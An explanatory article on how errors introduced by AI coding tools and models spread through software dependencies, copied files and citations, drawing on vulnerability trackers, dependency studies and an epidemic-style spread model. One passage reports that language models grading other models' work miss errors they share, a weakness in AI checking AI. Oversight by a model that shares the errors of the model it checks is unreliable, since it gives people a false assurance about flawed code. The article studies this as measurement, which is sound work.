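# How AI-introduced errors spread through software and reference works

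## What it means for an error to spread by reuse

Programmers build software largely out of other software, and writers build papers, encyclopedias and manuals out of earlier texts, so a mistake in one work can be copied into many others. People passed on mistakes this way long before computers, but language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, now write part of the material that others reuse. Many programmers work through a coding agent, a language model that uses tools to read a code base, edit files and run commands, and then uses the results in its next step. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents daily at work.

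An AI-introduced error is a mistake that first entered code, documentation or a reference text through an AI system's output, regardless of who approved it afterwards. Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker of security flaws introduced by AI coding tools, applies the same principle by tracing each fix back to the change that introduced the flaw and checking that change for an AI tool's signature. If an AI agent copies a flaw that a person wrote, it is spreading a human error.

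In an invented example, a developer who maintains a small file-upload package asks a coding agent for a function that keeps visitors inside the folder `/uploads`. The agent writes a line that accepts any path beginning with those characters. It passes every test, but it also accepts `/uploads-private`, which is a different folder. The developer approves the line and publishes it. Over the next year, a web-shop program starts loading the package by name, and a programmer on another project pastes the function into her own files. A security handbook recommends the same check, citing the package's documentation. Then a user notices the flaw, and the developer corrects it that afternoon. The web shop gets the correction with its next update, but the pasted function and the handbook keep the faulty check until someone happens to review them.

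The package in this story is upstream, and the three works that reuse it are downstream. Each reuses it by a different route.

### Live links, copies and citations

A package is a unit of reusable code with a name and a version number. Public services called package registries distribute packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A program's dependencies are the packages it loads by name and needs in order to run, and dependencies have dependencies of their own. *What Is Under the Hood?* (Tamanna and Uddin, 2026), a study of construction-industry software, gives the example of a tool that detects protective gear. Its developers declare an image-processing package as a dependency, and that package requires others that the developers never chose and may not know about. These other packages are called transitive dependencies, and a flaw in any of them can reach the tool.

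Someone who reuses code in this way takes on the whole package, including its flaws, and keeps a record of where the code came from. A file called a manifest lists the direct dependencies, usually with a range of acceptable versions. A second file, the lockfile, records the exact versions installed. Because of these records, a fresh installation can fetch a corrected version even if nobody on the project has heard of the error, and a scanner can compare the list with published warnings. Many warnings carry a CVE identifier, a number from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The catalogue has one record for each vulnerability it lists, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*.

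Even so, the correction is only partly automatic. A lockfile keeps the old version in place until someone updates it, and a scanner only reports the problem. Of the 494 code repositories Tamanna and Uddin managed to scan, 395 (80%) contained a dependency version with a published warning against it, though the applications may never run some of the flawed code. The CVE catalogue also covers only security flaws. An AI-written function that rounds a tax amount the wrong way gets no CVE, so these scanners won't flag it.

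When developers copy code, they get the version that existed that day and usually lose the link to its source. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 events in which developers copied files between projects. Only 4.3% left a recoverable record of where the file came from, and 2.0% recorded a version that anyone could check. Without a name and a version, a dependency scanner cannot match the copy to a warning, and the copy receives no updates. A flaw that human programmers had left in the compression library zlib stayed unpatched for nearly nine years in a copy inside another project, PointCloudLibrary. The study counted only exact copies, but developers also alter what they paste. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) points out that the resulting variants, scattered over many projects, cannot always be merged back into one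 shared package. Errors can also spread without pasting, because coding agents imitate flawed code already in a project when they write new code, as Sun and colleagues found.

Errors persist in copied prose much as they do in copied code. The European Union corrects its laws through separate notices and leaves the original publication unchanged. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for 2,082 errors that such notices had corrected, using a public collection of EU law that developers use to train language models, and found 1,989 of them (95.5%) still in the text. The exact figure depends on a search rule that Gracia lengthened after the first version failed a check, but there is little doubt that the errors generally persist, because the files Gracia inspected contained no correction notices.

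An error can also spread through one kind of reuse and then another. The mapping library gdal reuses image code from another library, LibTIFF, and 20,768 repositories depend on gdal. According to He and colleagues, gdal's maintainers applied a security fix from LibTIFF within three days, but the fix took at least 61 days to reach those repositories.

An author who cites a paper for a claim reuses that claim. The reference still points to the source, but readers learn that the source has changed only if they follow it. Journals announce retractions in separate notices, and an author who has already read the paper has little reason to go back. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Of these, 212 (53%) were cited by works published at least a year after the retraction. Such citations rarely mention the retraction. *Do links to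 retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports that Hsiao and Schneider found a mention in 5.4% of the passages citing retracted papers after retraction. A late citation does not prove that an error passed on, because the citing author may rely on another part of the paper or merely mention it. Gracia could confirm only 24 late citations by reading them. Fifteen of the 24 relied on the retracted results, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate.

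Authors sometimes copy only the reference, without opening the work. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) studied 4,301 citations of one well-known physics paper. They found misprints in the volume, page or year of 196 citations, but only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. They concluded that most citers had copied the entry from somebody else's reference list. A fabricated reference to a work that does not exist can spread in the same way.

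### The spread number

How far an error gets depends on how many works reuse a flawed one, and on how often the error slips through when they do. The spread number multiplies the two:

R = m × s

Here m is the average number of reuses per flawed work, and s is the share of reuses in which the error passes unnoticed. R is then the average number of further works that inherit the error from one flawed work. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for disease. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) defines the basic reproductive number as the expected number of secondary cases that a typical infected individual causes, with a threshold of one for sustained spread.

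Suppose that three other works reuse each flawed work, so m = 3, and that the error goes unnoticed in 30% of reuses. Then R = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The first flawed work leads on average to 0.9 others, those lead to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 more, the next round adds 0.73, and so on. The whole series is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

so one error ends up in ten works on average, the first included. Now let s rise to 0.4. R becomes 1.2, each round is larger than the one before, and the sum has no limit. The number of affected works can grow until reuse runs out. These values of m and s are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from measurements, but they bring out how much depends on small differences in checking near the threshold. With m = 3, cutting s from 0.3 to 0.2 brings the average total down from 10 works to 2.5.

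A typical error reaches fewer works than the average of ten. If reuses occur independently and at random (a Poisson distribution), then at R = 0.9 about 41% of errors never leave the work they started in, while just under 2% reach a hundred works or more. Even above the threshold, at R = 1.2, about 69% of errors die out by chance.

The misprints allow a rough estimate of R. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith show that, for chains that eventually die out, the best estimate of R is the share of all cases that came from another case. Of the 196 misprinted citations, 45 were first appearances and 151 were repeats, which gives R = 151/196, or about 0.77, and an average of 4.4 misprinted citations per original slip. (Simkin and Roychowdhury also use the letter R, but for the share of citers who read the original.) For comparison, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimate that monkeypox had a reproductive number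 of 0.30 among people in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s. The misprint estimate uses counts from 2002, when the paper was still gathering citations, and assumes that no two people made the same slip independently.

### What the formula leaves out

The largest simplification is using a single average, m, because most works are reused little and a few are reused an enormous amount. In Gracia's sample, the median retracted paper had one late citation and the mean was 5.6, because one paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 late citations. Software is just as uneven. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) looked for known vulnerabilities in the dependency networks of about 1.08 million JavaScript packages, and the seven most frequent vulnerabilities made up a quarter of the cases it found. Whatever the average is, an error in an obscure package will probably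 not spread, while an error in one of the few central packages starts with thousands of reuses.

This unevenness can undermine the threshold. In *Bug propagation and debugging in asymmetric software structures*, Challet and Lombardoni mapped the dependencies among 1,460 packages of a Linux system and the function calls inside several large programs. They then modeled networks in which each link passes on a fault with probability p, which roughly corresponds to s. When reuse is as concentrated as it was in their data, a single bug can affect about as large a share of the network at a low p as at p = 1. Better checking at each step then reduces the spread less than R = m × s implies. However, the model leaves out repairs and gives every link the same p.

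According to *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025), an epidemic can sustain itself even when each case infects fewer than one other person on average, if people who infect many others tend to infect people who do the same. In the model, even a weak correlation of this kind raised the size of a one-in-a-hundred outbreak from about 100 cases to about 1,000. The software analogy would be heavily used packages that rely on other heavily used packages, though the model concerns disease.

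The formula also omits repair. Correcting the source ends new reuse of the flawed version, at least by live link, so m should count only the reuses that happen before the correction. Robinson and colleagues found that an average of about four years and eleven months passed between the first vulnerable version of an npm package and its fix. The total of 1/(1 − R) also counts every work that ever contained the error, including some that have since lost it through an update.

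Finally, the formula uses the same s at every step, which assumes that each check is independent of the earlier ones. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, 9% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 30% do when they miss the same errors. An error that has survived one check is likely to be of a kind that similar checks miss, so s tends to rise along the chain.

When one language model checks another's work, it is likely to miss errors that it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked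 wrong answers as right if it shared the mistake. The 60% figure cannot be assumed to hold for code review today, because code review is very different from answering multiple-choice questions and the models tested are now old.

### The same mistake without spread

The same wrong line can appear in a thousand projects without having spread from one to another. A thousand developers may each have asked the same language model for the same function and received the same faulty line. A mistake made separately in many places because people used the same or similar models is a common-cause error.

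The idea comes from reliability engineering, where it explains why a backup pump may fail together with the pump it backs up. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) also requires that the components fail close together in time and through "a single shared cause and coupling mechanism". The coupling mechanism is whatever exposes all the components to that cause, such as a common design or maintenance routine. For code and text that AI systems produce, the coupling mechanism is the shared model.

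Errors that spread by reuse and common-cause errors need different remedies. When an error spreads by reuse, it helps to correct the source early and warn everyone downstream, because each reuse prevented also prevents the reuses that would have followed from it. These steps don't help against a common-cause error. No project took the line from another, so correcting it in one leaves the other 999 unchanged, and each project has to find its own instance. R can be zero while the number of flawed projects keeps rising. New instances will keep appearing until the model's developer changes the model or its users add a check that doesn't miss the same errors. Switching to a different company's model may be less of a safeguard than it looks, given what Kim and colleagues found.

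Telling a copied error from one that arose independently requires knowing which work came first and whether whoever produced the later one had access to it. Identical mistakes used to be fairly strong evidence of copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury could infer from repeated misprints that reference lists had been copied, because two people seldom mistype the same digit in the same way. That inference is weaker with language models, since one model can give the same error to many users who have never seen each other's work.

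An experiment can separate errors that models produce on their own from errors that spread by reuse, even where the historical record cannot. Sun and colleagues gave coding agents identical programming tasks in repositories that differed only in the neighbouring code, which was secure, insecure or absent. Flaws that appeared without neighbouring code came from the models themselves. The agents produced more flaws when the neighbouring code was insecure, and that increase is the effect of spread. Outside the laboratory, both processes can contribute to the same error. An invented package name such as react-codeshift can reach some projects directly from a model and others through copied files.

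## How AI errors enter code, and how many have been found

An AI-introduced error enters a project when somebody accepts the change that contains it. Programmers save their changes in bundles called commits and usually submit them to a project as a pull request, which the maintainers can accept or reject. Version-control software records every commit, and researchers have learned most of what they know about AI's mistakes in real software by searching those records.

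### How much new code AI writes

The highest figures for AI's share of new code come from companies describing their own work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). A year earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the share there at up to 30%, one of several such statements listed in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). Outsiders cannot check either number, because most of the code is private. GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, has broader data, which put the share of pull requests started by AI agents at over 40% in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million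 pull requests*.

Independent counts are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which samples public pull requests on GitHub, found signs of an agent's involvement in 32.5% of them up to 27 September 2026. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026 across a million repositories of critical open-source software. Timing probably explains part of the gap between 10% and 32.5%, since GitHub's own figure more than doubled between March and September. Maintainers of critical software may also be slower to adopt agents.

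All of the outside counts are minimums, because they miss AI work that leaves no trace. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: bot accounts, phrases in commit messages, tags on authors' names, and configuration files that particular agents use. Searching for the bot account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 28,154 commits. Adding phrases in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, thirty times as many. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as the programmer types, had left configuration files in 92,276 projects by December 2024 but showed up in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

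None of these measures gives AI's share of all new code. A pull request can contain one line or ten thousand, and the maintainers may reject it. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed in 2025. That figure depends on their guesses and on what they counted as assistance. EconoTimes concludes that the share for the whole industry remains unmeasured. The figures do support the narrower claim that by autumn 2026 agents were opening roughly a third or more of the public pull requests on GitHub.

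### From a published flaw back to an AI tool

The most direct evidence that AI-introduced errors reach working software comes from Vibe Security Radar, which a laboratory at Georgia Tech started in May 2025. It works backwards from flaws that are already public. Suppose that somebody had published a security warning about the invented file-upload package, whose check let visitors into `/uploads-private`. The tracker would process it in five steps:

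1. It collects the warning from public databases of security advisories, which include CVE records and notices without a CVE number.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, first through links in the advisory and then by searching GitHub.
3. It runs a command called git blame on the files that the fix changed. For each line, git blame shows the last commit that altered it, which here would be the one that added the faulty path check.
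4. It searches that commit for the signature of any of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address. It ignores ordinary automation, such as bots that only update dependencies.
5. A language model examines the fix to establish what the flaw was, and then assesses whether the signed commit caused it. If the model finds a causal link unlikely for every signed commit, the tracker drops the case.

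Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, whose published coverage ends on 24 March 2026, listed 78 AI-linked cases among 46,831 advisories. Forty-three were critical or high in severity. One case was in OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI agent to people's chat accounts. OpenClaw kept a list of the senders allowed to give it commands, but it checked both each sender's fixed account number and their display name against it. An attacker could therefore pass the check by changing their display name to match an entry on the list.

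The tracker found about 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the monthly figures as 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. Flaws are counted in the month they were disclosed, so one counted in March may have entered the code much earlier. The rise fits the rapid growth in the use of agents, and it doesn't show that a typical line of AI code was getting worse.

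### Why the count is not a rate

Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives about 0.2%, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. The tracker could trace only the 24% of advisories, about 11,200, that came with a fix it could use. Among those, it recognises AI's involvement only where a signature survives.

OpenClaw shows how much the second limit matters. The project has over 300 security advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code, but its developers have removed most traces of the tools. The tracker's founder, Hanqing Zhao, told Infosecurity Magazine that his team could confirm only around 20 of the advisories as AI-introduced. He estimates from projects like this one that the true number across open-source software is five to ten times the tracker's count, or roughly 400 to 700. That is an informed guess, and nobody has established how many of the other 280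 or so OpenClaw advisories come from human mistakes. The project also accounts for about a quarter of all confirmed cases, so the total depends a good deal on one unusual program.

Zhao has also argued that the low count must be due to blind spots. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he says that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits. If AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities (the count a few days earlier), its code would have to be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, which he does not find credible. The blind spots are real, but Zhao does not account for how long flaws go unfixed. Robinson and colleagues found a delay of almost five years for npm packages, so many flaws that developers fixed in early 2026 must date from before coding agents existed, and AI's share of them would be small even with perfect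 detection. The gap between AI's share of commits and its share of vulnerabilities is also smaller when measured against only the 11,200 advisories with a usable fix. Seventy-eight cases out of 11,200 is 0.7%, about a sixth of 4%, whereas 74 out of 50,000 is 0.15%, about a twenty-seventh.

The 78 cases are a lower bound only if they were all correctly traced to AI, and some may not have been. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes automatic tracing by blame as unreliable, and reports that AI agents reduce the problem but do not solve it. If someone had reindented the faulty path check, blame could stop at that harmless commit. A fix that only adds a missing check is even harder to trace, because it replaces no line. A signature proves only that a tool took part in the commit. The developer may have typed the faulty line, or the agent may have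 copied it from human code nearby.

Signatures also distort comparisons between tools. Of the 35 cases in March, 27 involved Claude Code and 4 involved GitHub Copilot. Claude Code signs its commits by default, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace, so these counts are weak evidence of which tool makes more mistakes.

### Identifying AI code by its style

A program that could recognise AI-written code by its style would not need signatures. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a detector and applied it to files changed between January 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They report that the share of files written by AI ranged from 25% in Java to 45% in TypeScript. They add in the abstract that near-identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects, which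 would make them common-cause errors.

The detector combines five programs designed to spot AI-written prose. Wang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of AI and human files, taking the human files from 2008 to 2010 to ensure that no language model had written or edited them. It flagged 72.2% of the AI files (its recall), and 71.6% of the files it flagged were from AI (its precision). Given 1,000 files of each kind, it would therefore flag 722 AI files and about 286 human files (722/0.716 − 722), which means it mistakes about 29% of human files for AI.

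If the same error rate held on GitHub, a collection with no AI code at all would appear to be 29% AI-written. The reported figure for Java is lower than that. The true share, a, can be worked out from the share flagged:

flagged share = 0.722a + 0.286(1 − a)

The detector flagged 45.4% for TypeScript, which gives a true share of about 39%. It flagged around 33% for JavaScript, which gives a true share of 10%. For Java, the calculation gives a negative share, which is impossible.

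Because the answer is no, the error rate does not carry over exactly. It must be much lower for some files, since the detector flagged fewer than 10% of configuration and data files. But Wang and colleagues did not measure the error rate on recent human code, so we cannot tell from their percentages how much of the code came from AI. The trend over time is also doubtful, because real adoption is unlikely to have peaked before the tools became popular. By their measure, AI's contribution was already 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. It then fell to about 55% and returned to 65% in 2025.

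The security results have the same weakness. The detector attributed fewer than a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI, and its false alarms alone could produce more than that. If AI had introduced 10% of the vulnerabilities, then at the tested error rates, people would have written 78% of the vulnerable code that the detector flagged as AI's.

Wang and colleagues also contradict themselves on whether AI makes software safer, and do not reconcile their accounts. In one section, they subtract AI's share of fixes from its share of newly introduced vulnerabilities and get a positive number for every programming language, from 0.4 points for Rust to 7.6 for C#. They first conclude from this that AI does more harm than good. A few paragraphs later, they describe the same scores as showing a "relatively positive" effect on security, and then a negative one. In a later section, they report that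 AI's share of fixes exceeded its share of new vulnerabilities for most of the period, and call AI "a powerful provider of net security utility".

The body of the paper does not compare flawed code from different projects or count recurring templates. The closest result is that the detector flagged unusually many files as AI-written for a few types of flaw, including 50.7% for one involving wrongly escaped output and 43.1% for one involving weak cryptography. The claim about templates may still be true, but a detector that mistook formulaic human code for AI code could produce the same pattern. Zhao likewise expects the same bugs to turn up wherever developers use the same models, but neither he nor Wang and colleagues have counted them.

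### Comparisons with human code

Some developers label AI-written code with comments such as "by ChatGPT". Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for such comments in February 2024 and collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. After they removed files where the search words appeared outside a comment, 7,117 remained. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known patterns of weakness without running it, found at least one security weakness in 861 of these, or 12.1%. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python and about 9% for JavaScript.

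These labels are more trustworthy than a style detector, but they don't show where the AI-written code ends. Schreiber and Tippe counted everything below the comment as AI-written, yet the first weakness typically came 43 lines further down, in code a person may have written. They acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards learners. More than 90% of it came from ChatGPT versions from early 2024 or before. Most importantly, the study has no control group. Without knowing how often CodeQL would flag similar human-written files, we can't tell whether 12.1% is high.

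Laboratory tests of models also usually lack scores for human programmers on the same tasks, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that the security company Veracode followed more than 100 models for a year, and their code passed its security checks 56% of the time. Progress was still slow by October, with Claude and GPT-6 models in the lead, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. Such a test can rank models and track them over time, but it can't compare them with human programmers. Security tests also concentrate on tasks where a dangerous mistake is easy to make, so a 44% failure rate doesn't mean that 44% of AI-written code in use is insecure.

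Experiments with a human control group have produced conflicting results. Schreiber and Tippe describe one by Perry and colleagues in which participants using Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, introduced more vulnerabilities than a control group and were more confident in their solutions. Sandoval and colleagues ran a similar experiment and did not find this harm. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

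*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared how often agents' and people's pull requests in real projects contained commits that introduced bugs. It found the bugs by searching for commits that fixed them, using words such as "crash" or "broken". People's pull requests were slightly more likely to contain the commits that introduced these bugs, but the difference was small at every stage of development. The agents' record improved over the period, although only one quarter-to-quarter change was statistically significant.

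This is a better comparison than a scan of AI code alone, but it does not match agents and people by task. If maintainers give agents the simpler jobs, the agents will look safer than they are. Code from a programmer who accepts Copilot's suggestions also counts as human, because the suggestions leave no mark, and this would make the two groups look more alike. The study covers bugs in general, and agents could do as well as people on those while doing worse on security. On this evidence, AI-written code clearly contains many flaws, but nobody has shown that current agents introduce more of them than people doing the same work.

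### What kinds of mistakes, and how long they last

The confirmed cases include command injection, where a program runs an attacker's text as an instruction, and authentication bypass, where it lets someone in without checking their identity. Both are long-known types of flaw. Schreiber and Tippe also found passwords written directly into the code, and database queries that an attacker could rewrite.

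It is less clear how often AI gets permissions wrong. Wang and colleagues classify only 9.6% of AI's vulnerabilities as access control problems, compared with 62.7% as problems with checking and encoding input. They conclude that AI's flaws come more from small coding patterns than from faulty logic. Yet four of the ten most recent cases displayed by Georgia Tech SSLab involve software that trusted someone it should not have. In one, an OpenClaw plug-in accepted every sender when its list of allowed senders was empty. Zhao calls it "a design flaw" when an agent builds something without authentication. Such errors may be more common now that agents write whole features instead of just completing lines, but ten cases, half of them from OpenClaw, are too few to confirm a shift.

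Ordinary bugs rarely get an advisory, so the tracker misses them. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) instead searches for commit messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". This method can find any kind of mistake, but only if the person who fixed it blamed the tool in the commit message.

The best figures on how long AI's mistakes last come from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which tracked 464,900 issues introduced by AI-authored commits and found 105,364 of them (22.7%) still in the latest version of the code. The share was 28.2% for issues three to six months old and 19.4% for those six to nine months old, but it did not fall steadily with age, and some issues had survived for longer than nine months. The study also found that AI-authored commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, though they removed slightly more code smells (signs of poor structure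 that make code harder to maintain) than they added.

These figures don't include a comparison with human-written code, so they don't show whether AI's mistakes last longer than people's. An issue can also disappear because someone deleted or rewrote the file without noticing the mistake. The study covered only the latest version of each project, so an issue that is gone from that version may remain in older releases that other programs load, and in code that people copied before the issue was removed.

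## How a flaw in one package reaches the programs that depend on it

Developers fix a flaw in a package by publishing a new release, but the flawed releases usually stay in the registry. A program's installer, the tool that fetches its packages, determines which release of each the program receives.

### How an installer chooses versions

npm packages have three-part version numbers, such as 3.1.0. By convention, developers raise the last part for a bug fix, the middle part for a new feature that won't disturb existing users, and the first part (the major version) for a change that may break programs using the package. A developer who needs a package can pin it, which means asking for one exact version, or can give a range. In npm, `^3.1.0` accepts any version from 3.1.0 up to but not including 4.0.0, while `~3.1.0` stops short of 3.2.0.

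The installer begins with the packages that the program itself asks for, moves on to the ones that those packages ask for, and continues until nothing is missing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees*, set out what npm does with each request:

1. If it has already installed a version within the range, in a folder that the requesting package can use, it reuses that version.
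2. Otherwise, it picks the newest version in the range.
3. It puts that version in a shared top folder, or further down if the top folder already holds another version of the same package.

Several packages can therefore share one copy of a dependency, and one program can contain two versions of the same package. The result of the process is called a dependency tree.

Because the second step depends on which versions are newest that day, two installations a month apart can produce different dependency trees unless the project has a lockfile. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) describe lockfiles as giving developers a choice between uniform installations and up-to-date dependencies.

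### One flaw and its fix

Suppose the invented file-upload package is called `uploads`, and a clinic's booking program depends on it indirectly. The program requires a package called `forms`, which requires `attachments`, which requires `uploads` at `^3.1.0`. The faulty path check first appears in `uploads` 3.2.0. When the clinic's developers next refresh their lockfile, the installer picks 3.2.0 because it is the newest version in that range. The developers receive the faulty check without changing their own code, and they may never have heard of `uploads`.

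The maintainer then publishes the correction as 3.2.1. If all goes well, the clinic's next refresh brings it in, and the maintainers of `forms` and `attachments` don't have to do anything. But the fix can stall at any level. The clinic may keep its old lockfile for a year. If `attachments` had pinned `uploads` at 3.2.0, its maintainers would first have to publish a new release. And if the maintainer of `uploads` had made the correction only in version 4, it would fall outside the range that `attachments` accepts.

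A second dependency on the same package can also keep the fix out. Suppose the booking program uses another package, `avatars`, which pins `uploads` at 3.2.0. npm resolves that request first, because `avatars` is closer to the program, and puts 3.2.0 in the top folder. It then reuses that flawed copy for `attachments`, because 3.2.0 is within the range, even though the range also allows the corrected version. If the maintainers of `attachments` raise their minimum to 3.2.1, npm installs a second copy for `attachments`, and `avatars` keeps the flawed one.

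A program often depends on the same vulnerable package through several overlapping paths. Liu and colleagues worked out the dependency trees of over ten million npm package versions as they stood at the end of 2020. Versions with any vulnerable dependency had an average of four vulnerable packages in their trees, with about eight paths to each. But in half of the affected versions, all of those paths went through one direct dependency, so developers could often remove them all by updating or replacing that package.

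Liu and colleagues also followed 243,448 cases in which a flaw entered a dependency tree. In 60% of them, new releases removed the flaw, after an average of 371 days. In the other 40%, the flaw remained when the study ended. A pinned version appeared in 53% of the dependency paths where the flaw remained, compared with 26% of those where it was removed. The newest permitted version of the last package in the path still had the flaw in 62% of the paths where it remained, compared with 16% of the others.

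### How far known flaws reach

None of the studies that measure how far flaws spread through dependencies separates flaws written by AI from those written by people, and the older studies predate coding agents. Zimmermann and colleagues, using npm data up to April 2018, found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. They reported that up to 40% of all packages depended on code with a publicly known vulnerability. Liu and colleagues found that 20% of packages had a vulnerable dependency in at least one version, and 16% had one in their latest version. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between 40% and 20%, since Zimmermann and colleagues defined their network by package names, while Liu and colleagues resolved exact versions.

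The most recent npm figure is 21.6%, from Robinson and colleagues, who checked the default or latest stable version of each package in their sample. The most comparable earlier figure is the 16% for latest versions. The apparent rise does not prove that npm became less safe, because Robinson and colleagues looked for 1,515 known vulnerabilities and Liu and colleagues for 815. Robinson and colleagues also report that each affected package influences 3.6 others on average, but this number does not measure spread. They calculated it by dividing 50% by 13.9%, two figures that describe how concentrated the dependencies are.

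In Maven, the main package system for Java, most exposure to vulnerabilities comes from packages that developers did not choose themselves. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) examined 4.1 million releases and found that 1% had a vulnerability of their own, while another 46.8% were exposed only through their dependencies. *Decoding Dependency Risks* (2025) puts the share at 62.89%, counting only the latest release of each package and following dependencies three levels down.

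A few flaws account for a large share of these totals. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) matched 832 Maven vulnerabilities with the projects that depended on a vulnerable version. The median vulnerability reached 9 projects, the mean was 53, and the largest reached 4,386. The top 1% of vulnerabilities accounted for 39% of the exposure.

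### Log4Shell

The best-known case of a widespread flaw is Log4Shell, which became public on 9 December 2021. It was in log4j, a package that Java programs use to log what they do, and it let attackers run their own code on servers. The vulnerable feature was on by default in many versions. A week after the disclosure, Google (2021) counted 35,863 Java packages that depended on the affected code, over 8% of the main Maven registry. The average vulnerability in that registry affected 2% of packages, and the median less than 0.1%.

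That count was about twice what it should have been, because it included packages that used only log4j-api, a companion package that the CVE record originally listed as affected. After the record was corrected, Google put the number at just over 17,000, or about 4%, and added a note to the top of its article. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) still gave the first count, as around 35,000 projects and 8%.

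Only about 7,000 of the packages in the first count depended on log4j directly. For over 80%, log4j was more than one level down, most often five. Depth matters more in Java than in npm because Java developers usually name one exact version instead of a range. Maven uses that version unless another version of the same package appears earlier in the tree. If the clinic's program were written in Java, a corrected `uploads` would not reach it automatically. The maintainers of `attachments` would have to publish a release that names the new `uploads`, and then the maintainers of `forms` would have to publish one that names the new `attachments`, before the clinic could update. The clinic could avoid the wait by naming the corrected `uploads` itself, but its developers would have to know that their program used `uploads`.

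npm's ranges let a fix through faster, but as Google points out, they also let in new problems. The faulty check in `uploads` 3.2.0 reached the clinic in just this way.

### How long fixes take

Most vulnerabilities have a fix before the public warning. Robinson and colleagues found that 83% of npm vulnerabilities did, with the fix typically coming 19 days before the warning. In Hasan and colleagues' Maven data, the figure was about 82%, and for the rest, projects waited between a few days and over four months after the warning for a corrected release. PyPI may have been slower. Mir and colleagues cite an earlier study by Alfadel and colleagues in which half of the vulnerabilities there were patched only after the public announcement.

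The longer delay comes after the fix is released. Hasan and colleagues could date 1,677 cases in which a Maven project moved to a corrected version. The median project updated 86 days after the fix was released, and 85% of the projects updated only after the vulnerability had become public. These delays add up when every project in a chain of dependencies must publish a new release to pass on the fix. If three projects in a row each took 86 days, the last would have the fix after about 258 days.

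These cases are only 3.8% of the 44,450 pairings of a vulnerability with a dependent project. They include only projects that did update, so they don't show how many never will. Google's figures for earlier critical Java vulnerabilities suggest the number that never update is large, because only 48% of the affected packages had a corrected release. Log4Shell drew an unusually fast response, and 13% of the packages in the first count had a corrected release within a week.

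Projects are slow to update partly because most of them don't respond to the warning. Hasan and colleagues sampled 171 of the pull requests and issue reports behind the updates, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. The others were routine updates that happened to include the fix.

### When the flawed code never runs

A program can contain a flawed package and still be safe. The clinic's program is at risk only if it calls the faulty path check, visitors can influence the path it checks, and the server has a folder, such as `/uploads-private`, that the flaw would expose. Reachability analysis tests the first condition. A tool maps which functions call which others, then searches for a chain of calls from the program's own code to the flawed function.

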